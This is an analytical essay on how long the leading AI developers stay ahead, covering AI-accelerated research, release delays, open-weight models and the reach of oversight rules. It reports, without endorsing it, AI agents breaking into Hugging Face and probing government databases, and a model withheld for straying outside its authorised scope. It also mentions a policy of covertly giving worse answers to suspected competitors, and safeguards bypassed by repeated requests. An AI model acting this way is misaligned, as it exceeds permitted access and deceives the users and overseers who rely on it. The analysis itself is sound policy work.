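A large company can fall well behind and get most of the way back in about a year, as Meta did. Its Llama 3.1 405B was only one point behind the best model in July 2024, but nine months later Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 points behind, despite Meta being one of the world's richest companies. Meta then rebuilt its effort around a new laboratory and a closed model, Muse Spark, which was six points behind in April 2026. It has made up more ground since. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Muse Spark 1.3 just behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a private test of office work. By the end of October, Meta's Muse Wonder was nine points behind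 Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index but one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which was then about two months old, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

SpaceXAI, which started as xAI in 2023, came closest of all, and its spending got it there in two years. Its Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, against 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Within a month, GPT-5 was three points ahead. Epoch AI's speculative estimates of training compute are 5 × 10²⁶ calculations for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, so xAI may have used seven or eight times as much compute and still fallen behind. By April 2026 its newest model was more than nine points behind, though Grok 4.6 narrowed the gap to six in August.

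The closest a Chinese model has come to the lead in Epoch AI's data is 2.7 points, by a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was three points behind in January 2025. The best Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 were mostly five to eight points behind, so Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of the lead without getting closer to it. They do better on some kinds of work, such as knowledge work, where Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Gemini 4 Carbon, as did Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder.

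The French company Mistral AI is the clearest case of a developer dropping out of the leading group. Its Large 2 model was 2.5 points behind the best model in July 2024, and its Medium 3.5 was 19 points, or about 16 months, behind in April 2026. Medium 3.5 may not be meant to compete with the largest models, but the data include no better Mistral model.

The computing power needed to stay close to the lead has risen quickly. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, when GPT-4 was still unbeaten. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI, in fifth place, had six times as many. It has since rented out part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so that total may overstate what it has left for its own models.

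No company outside the three has topped the index in more than three years, which supports a fairly strong form of the origination claim. But Grok 4 missed the top score by less than the margin of error, so with slightly different luck there would be four record-setters.

### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons use models that Epoch AI or others could test, and the leaders don't release everything. For example, Epoch AI's data include an early version of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview but no overall score for it. OpenAI led the public index throughout the spring of 2026, although Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 when CAISI tested their ability to build attacks on a browser. The index may therefore have had the wrong company in first place, at least for some abilities.

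Companies hold back capabilities in different ways, and not all of these ways affect the measured lead. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only verified organisations can use it. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI also reserves a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, for approved customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. Restrictions like these hide what a model can do in one field but probably have little effect on its general score.

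Withholding or delaying a whole model matters more. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders on 28 October and to developers in general on 10 November. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI next released a new Astra to the public in mid-November. It must have had a model it thought worth releasing at least seven weeks before that, but nobody outside the company can say how good that model was.

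The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research with the company's permission and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice isn't new. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the three recent models were all better than anything the public had seen. Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR's report and may be one of them. If it is Model 2, Anthropic had it for more than three months before releasing it.

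The effect on a measured lead is simple to write down:

true lead = measured lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

where a delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose the leader waits four months and the follower one month. A measured lead of two months is then really five. If both wait four months, the measured lead is right. And if only the follower waits, the company that seems to be second could be first. Open-weight developers have less reason to wait than companies worried about misuse, so the usual estimates of their lag are probably too short.

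Outsiders cannot know how long OpenAI and Google wait before releasing a model, because METR's study covers only Anthropic. They also cannot tell whether a company keeps a model back because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to serve, or because the company prefers to use it for its own research.

### Whether AI-assisted research will widen the lead

One argument that the leaders will pull away rests on that last reason. Developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next model. A developer with a better model should do this faster, get a still better model sooner, and use that one the same way. Its lead would grow even if every developer kept the same share of the world's chips.

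The size of the effect depends on how much of the speed-up followers also get. Suppose a follower is five points behind and both sides gain 14 points a year, so the follower is about four months behind. If only the leader speeds up 1.9-fold, the gap grows to nearly 18 points in a year, which would take the follower 15 months to cover. If the follower gets the same speed-up four months after the leader, the gap settles at about nine points. The follower then covers nine points in about four months, so the lead in time is unchanged even though the gap in points has nearly doubled.

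Rivals can also get part of the leader's speed-up by doing research with the models it sells, but they can't use its internal models, which may be much better. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff put their productivity with the company's best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a poll on the company's chat system is weak evidence of how much it has risen.

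Anthropic's own index is consistent with this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic rated it with its own models. A larger AI-led share also needn't mean faster progress if the AI does the work no better than people did.

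METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, is that progress has been about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

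This is the strongest available evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it has a serious gap. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found convincing, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR also reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

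Anthropic says it must take much stronger precautions once its models speed up progress to two years' worth in one year, and in its August risk report it said it didn't believe they had reached that point. Earlier estimates of the speed-up were lower, at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one. thezvi attributes the rise to 1.9 to the extra data from internal models. With only the public models, one could still argue that the pace jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise didn't change. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its line.

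A twelvefold gain for individual staff is consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest as it was, the whole would go about twice as fast. The rest may well be experiments that must wait for chips. In that case the speed-up would soon depend on computing power again, and the developers with the most of it would benefit most.

Public scores are only weak evidence of an acceleration. Up to June 2026, the records on the ECI fit a straight line, and Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on it. Fable 5.2, at 174, was about six points above the line and just outside the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall. Between the two releases, Epoch AI changed its scoring method, which moved most scores by about a point, enough to put Fable 5.2 back inside the range. Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point".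 More data may not settle the question soon, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

METR's finding is about Anthropic's speed, and a widening lead would require Anthropic to speed up more than its rivals. The public scores don't show that it has sped up more than OpenAI, its closest rival. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year between October 2024 and September 2025, and 24 a year from then until Fable 5.2. OpenAI's rose about 13 a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and 21 a year from then until Astra. These rates depend on which releases one picks as endpoints, and a difference of three points a year is too small to mean anything.

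Google may be a different case. Its best ECI score rose from 153 in November 2025 to 166 for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, about 14 points a year, which is the old pace. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, still describe Argon as the closest Google had been to the leading edge since February, but three weeks later Fable 5.2 put it eight points behind. Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led the Artificial Analysis index, so Google could stop looking slower once its newer models have ECI scores.

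## Whether overseeing a few developers is still enough

Three companies have set every record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4, so a government that watches those three will usually learn of a new capability before outsiders have it. The lead-time claim is that this leaves enough time for safety work or defence. The stronger sufficiency claim is that overseeing the few leaders is enough to determine the outcome.

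### The preparation window

Defenders who can use the best closed systems have some time to prepare before a similar capability is free to download. AISI calls this preparation time, and estimates from its tests that it lasts four to seven months for the ability to break into computer systems. After that, the developer of the downloadable model can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often undo. AISI didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked a few more times.

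The usable time is shorter than the lag, because somebody first has to notice the capability and get the model to defenders:

usable window = lag − time to discover the capability − time to give defenders access

Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a developer may learn of some dangerous capabilities only after release. If finding such a capability takes a month and arranging access takes two weeks, a four-month lag leaves about 11 weeks.

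Developers can use more of the window by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A US executive order of June 2026 sets out a similar sequence. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model more broadly. "Trusted partners" get access next, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may get it too.

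Followers who need the leader's public outputs can't start catching up until the release, so those 30 days don't reduce the time defenders have to prepare. But if followers work independently, the government's month uses up a quarter of a four-month window before any hospital has seen the model.

A leader that wants time for its own safety work has to rely on its lead over the nearest rival. Since GPT-4, most of these leads have been about three months or less, and none has been much more than six. A company that stopped alone for the six months of control work in Bostrom's example would almost certainly lose its lead. The claim that a leader would have enough time for such work is therefore false, unless the leaders stop together.

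### Repairing software in four to seven months

Software flaws are a favourable case for the window, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker. Suppose a maker gets early access and needs two weeks to set up, six to search its code and discard false alarms, four to write and test repairs, and two to release them. Users then get the repairs after 14 weeks. If attackers can download the capability after four months, or about 17 weeks, users have about 3 weeks to install the repairs first. If the delay is seven months, or about 30 weeks, they have about 16.

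If half of the remaining users install it every *h* weeks, the share still exposed after *n* weeks is

exposed share = 2^(−*n*/*h*)

The table uses invented values of *h* for three kinds of system.

| System | Half of the remaining users install every | Still exposed, four-month window | Still exposed, seven-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 week | 13% | close to 0% |
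| Office software | 4 weeks | 59% | 6% |
| Hospital equipment | 26 weeks | 92% | 65% |

The three extra months matter a lot for office software but only a little for hospital equipment. A browser maker can cope with either window if 14 weeks is realistic.

The real task is harder because publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Researchers used published repairs to get GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox cheaply. Now that anyone can use such a model, the dangerous period for each new fix is between its publication and its installation. The work also never ends, because the best model changes about every seven weeks and a stronger one may find flaws that the last one missed.

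The window fails when defence takes years or when defenders don't know what to defend against, and they might then lose even with more and better AI. A software maker can search its own code for flaws, but defenders against a biological attack may not know which pathogen the attacker will choose. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record, and vaccinating billions of people took much longer. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach* favours open models but calls biosafety the most concerning risk, because releasing viruses is far cheaper than vaccinating everyone.

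A longer lead would help somewhat. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped evasion of chip export controls and distillation of American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a policy. Even two years wouldn't be enough to replace most of the world's old hospital equipment.

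### The best system or a good enough one

Some harms are possible only with an AI system better than the defenders' own. Examples are an attacker taking over a network guarded by the latest models, a government overpowering every rival, and people losing control of an AI that no other AI can contain. Other harms require only a fixed level of capability, such as running a fraud in 50 languages or breaking into an old, unpatched machine. Cyberattacks can be of either kind, depending on the target.

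Overseeing the leading developers is a reasonable way to address harms that require the best system, because only those developers have one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", provided that those risks come from the most capable models and their large-scale use. It stops working if a developer outside the government's reach takes the lead. This hasn't happened, as Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind for most of two years, but half a year is a small margin.

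If a harm requires only a fixed level of capability, overseeing the leading developers delays it by the time others take to catch up. Some dangerous capabilities may also appear first outside the leaders' models. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ calculations to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and that similar specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. An overseer who watches only the largest training runs wouldn't notice such a tool. The remaining options are broad defences, limits on what developers release, and controls on physical inputs, such as screening orders for DNA.

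The AI incidents that most alarmed Washington in 2026 came from the leading developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical Substack essay, says OpenAI's agents also spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system. These incidents are good evidence that overseeing the leading developers is necessary, but almost no evidence on whether it is enough, because none of them required an open-weight model.

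### Restricting the spread or adapting to it

People who want to restrict dangerous capabilities start from the fact that nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but developers can repair a closed model after release.

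Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving model weights only to responsible researchers, which would preserve outside scrutiny and give defenders more time.

Supporters of open weights reply that the same models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this claim overstated. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach* compares open models to a vaccine, because the threat of misuse forces society to build up its defences. The paper argues that if people relied on a few closed, well-behaved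 systems, they might relax, and a theft or a failure of control would then be catastrophic.

Other defenders worry most about who would control a closed technology. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the leading edge. His example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude could give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski faults the company for thinking the decision was its to make. He proposes a public research commons with its own computing power, though he admits its budget wouldn't match those of the largest companies.

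A similar worry applies to governments. Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, points out that under the June order, the government and a developer could keep a model to themselves and a few trusted partners indefinitely. Rules that make it enough to oversee a few projects can also give those projects and their overseer a lot of power.

Supporters of restricting open models and supporters of adapting to their spread disagree less than they seem to. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach* recommends that platforms reject high-risk models and that dangerous biological abilities be removed from open models, which it says would barely reduce their general usefulness. The case for restriction is strongest in biology, where defence is slowest. Adapting makes much more sense in software, because defenders can use the same model on their own code.

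Restrictions also have to cover the developers who publish their models. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. If American companies alone stopped publishing, the capabilities would still spread.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise. The leading developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow. The plan would give American regulators some influence over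 more of the models that people download, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the others.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still act after a model is published, but only at certain points. One of these is access to chips. On 16 November, the Trump administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Such rules can slow the training of the next model and limit how many copies of the current one a company can run, but they do nothing about a model file that someone attacking a hospital already has.

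### Whom the rules reach

The AI rules of late 2026 are mostly written as if only a few large developers were dangerous. The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering everyone. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, including foreign companies. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but their developers must still follow the copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data.

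The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft. This threshold was a reasonable way to pick out a few leaders in 2023, when almost only GPT-4 was above it. Dozens of models have reached it since, but DeepSeek-R1 was below it. A fixed threshold therefore covers many models that are no longer exceptional and misses some exceptional ones trained with less computation. The Commission can, however, designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

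Some American states, including Illinois and California, use revenue thresholds to help decide which developers their AI laws cover or how strictly. California's law took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. A revenue test doesn't depend on whether the weights are public or where the developer is.

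In practice, a revenue test favours followers. MiniMax and Z.ai each earned far less in 2025 than California's revenue threshold for 2026. Z.ai's revenue has since grown so fast that it may pass the threshold in 2027, though its training runs may still be too small for the law to apply. Revenue is also an especially poor measure of an open-weight developer's reach, because other companies host its models and keep most of the money.

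The White House accord of 29 September is the clearest example of a policy that assumes only a few projects lead. Its signatories are the five developers with the most computing power on Epoch AI's list (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The accord has no legal force and no penalties.

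No Chinese developer has signed the accord, and neither has Amazon, which published the best American open-weight model in December. The accord's controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) also observes. The accord has no separate provision for open weights, and a signatory that published a model couldn't monitor copies running on other people's machines.

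The accord has become more specific since October. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These changes make the promises easier to check, but they don't bring in anyone new.

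*Incumbent Advantage* objects that the accord asks its signatories for things they already do, and that its text suggests making these measures law later. Smaller and open-weight developers would then have to set up the same measures from scratch. The head of the Federal Trade Commission has similarly complained that companies use safety rules as a "moat". If overseeing a few developers is not enough, legislators face a choice between exempting the followers, which misses some of the danger, and regulating them, which may reduce their number.

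The American review of models before release is the least clear. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a definition of the covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model a few months behind the most advanced ones would never qualify, however dangerous its abilities were. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that open models would be exempt. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the government still hadn't published the framework by mid-October, and nobody outside could say exactly which models it covered.

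| Rule | What decides who is covered | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | Over 10²⁵ calculations, or designation | Same duties | Covered if they offer the model in the EU |
| California, strictest duties | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | No exemption | Covered on paper |
| White House accord | Signing it | No separate provision | None has signed |
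| US review before release | Matching the most advanced models | Reportedly exempt | Unclear |

The Center for American Progress calls the review de facto licensing. In June the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public use. No government could have done that to GLM-5.3 after Z.ai published it.

The US government has so far avoided direct limits on foreign open-weight models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials have discussed requiring American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, which Airbnb uses for customer service. That might reduce reliance on these models, but criminals wouldn't comply.

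### What a slowdown would cost the leaders

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The effect of slowing down depends on how the developers behind the leaders make progress.

At one extreme, followers can only copy the leaders and stay six months behind. At the other, they progress independently at the leaders' normal pace of 14 points a year on the ECI. In both cases, they start six months, or 7 points, behind. The table shows where the leaders stand after a year.

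| What the leaders do for a year | Followers only copy | Followers progress independently |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 7 points ahead | 7 points ahead |
| Go at half speed | 3.5 points ahead | Level |
| Stop completely | Level | 7 points behind |

If followers only copy, the leaders can pause for as long as they like without anyone passing them, and the whole world gets time to prepare. The leaders still lose their lead, because followers catch up with the last model before the pause. If followers can advance independently, a complete pause of more than six months lets them take the lead.

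Real followers are somewhere in between. *America First*, a Substack essay, argues that coordinated pacing in the United States would probably slow the development of open models elsewhere too. It starts from researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what drives the followers' progress, and describes its conclusion as speculation. The American agencies that called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese development would presumably agree with that conclusion.

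On the other hand, followers pay for a lot of research of their own, and people who train open models think that distillation accounts for a shrinking share of their progress. Z.ai probably built GLM-5.3 without training on Mythos Preview's outputs. But it knew that such a model was possible, and a restricted release doesn't prevent that form of copying, while a real slowdown would.

Anthropic attributes China's closeness partly to smuggled and rented chips, as well as to distillation. Chinese developers could keep using those chips if the leaders slowed down. If Anthropic is right about the chips, a slowdown on its own would shrink the lead more than the argument from distillation suggests. Combining it with effective chip controls would shrink the lead less than a slowdown alone.

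The evidence is too thin to put a number on how much followers depend on the leaders. Followers probably depend on them enough that a few months at reduced speed would shorten the leaders' lead by less than those few months. A year-long stop would probably still be very risky for the leaders, because followers can make progress on their own. A longer pause also lets in more competitors. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few actors have the capability, because falling costs keep increasing their number.

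The leaders could slow only their public releases. *America First* suggests that this might preserve the American lead, since internal progress could continue while followers lost access to new outputs. But slower releases would do little about dangers inside the companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during an internal test. The public would also know less about how far ahead the leaders were.

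A lead is useful for safety only if somebody uses it, so using it up isn't a mistake in itself. Running at half speed for four months could be worthwhile if the leaders spent that time finding out how to keep agents from escaping tests, but not if they resumed with the same problems and two more rivals.

### One Western project or several

Forethought concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging the Western projects into one would probably be bad. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but competition also pushes them to check each other's systems and publish safety research. The effect on racing with China is unclear, because pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead but also prompt China to speed up. A single project might be harder to steal from but would attract more serious attacks. Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate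 power, make a coup easier and leave everyone else with worse access to AI.

If overseeing a few projects isn't enough, the case for merging them gets weaker. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to stop minor actors from stealing dangerous models than to stop China from doing so. That benefit is small for capabilities that anyone can download a few months later, but it remains important for the newest systems, where theft could give a rival the lead. A merger could also end the race among Western developers, but competition from Chinese developers would still limit how long the merged project could pause.

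The case against a merger changes too, because open weights already provide part of what Forethought wants from competition. One of its remedies for a dominant project is to make it sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. The lag formula gives 11 months for a tenfold gap, and open-weight models trail by much less than that. As long as their developers keep publishing the weights, outsiders have better models than the remedy would give them.

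That reduces the worry about access more than the worry about power. A merged project would still have the newest models. If it combined the five leading developers, it would also have up to about half of the world's AI computing power, so rivals using downloaded models could not run a comparable number of agents. A government could also try to make oversight sufficient again by suppressing open weights, but removing outsiders' models would give the merged project even more power. On balance, the fact that overseeing a few developers is no longer enough weakens the case for a merger more than the case against it, because the benefits of a merger depend on containing capabilities and most of the danger doesn't.
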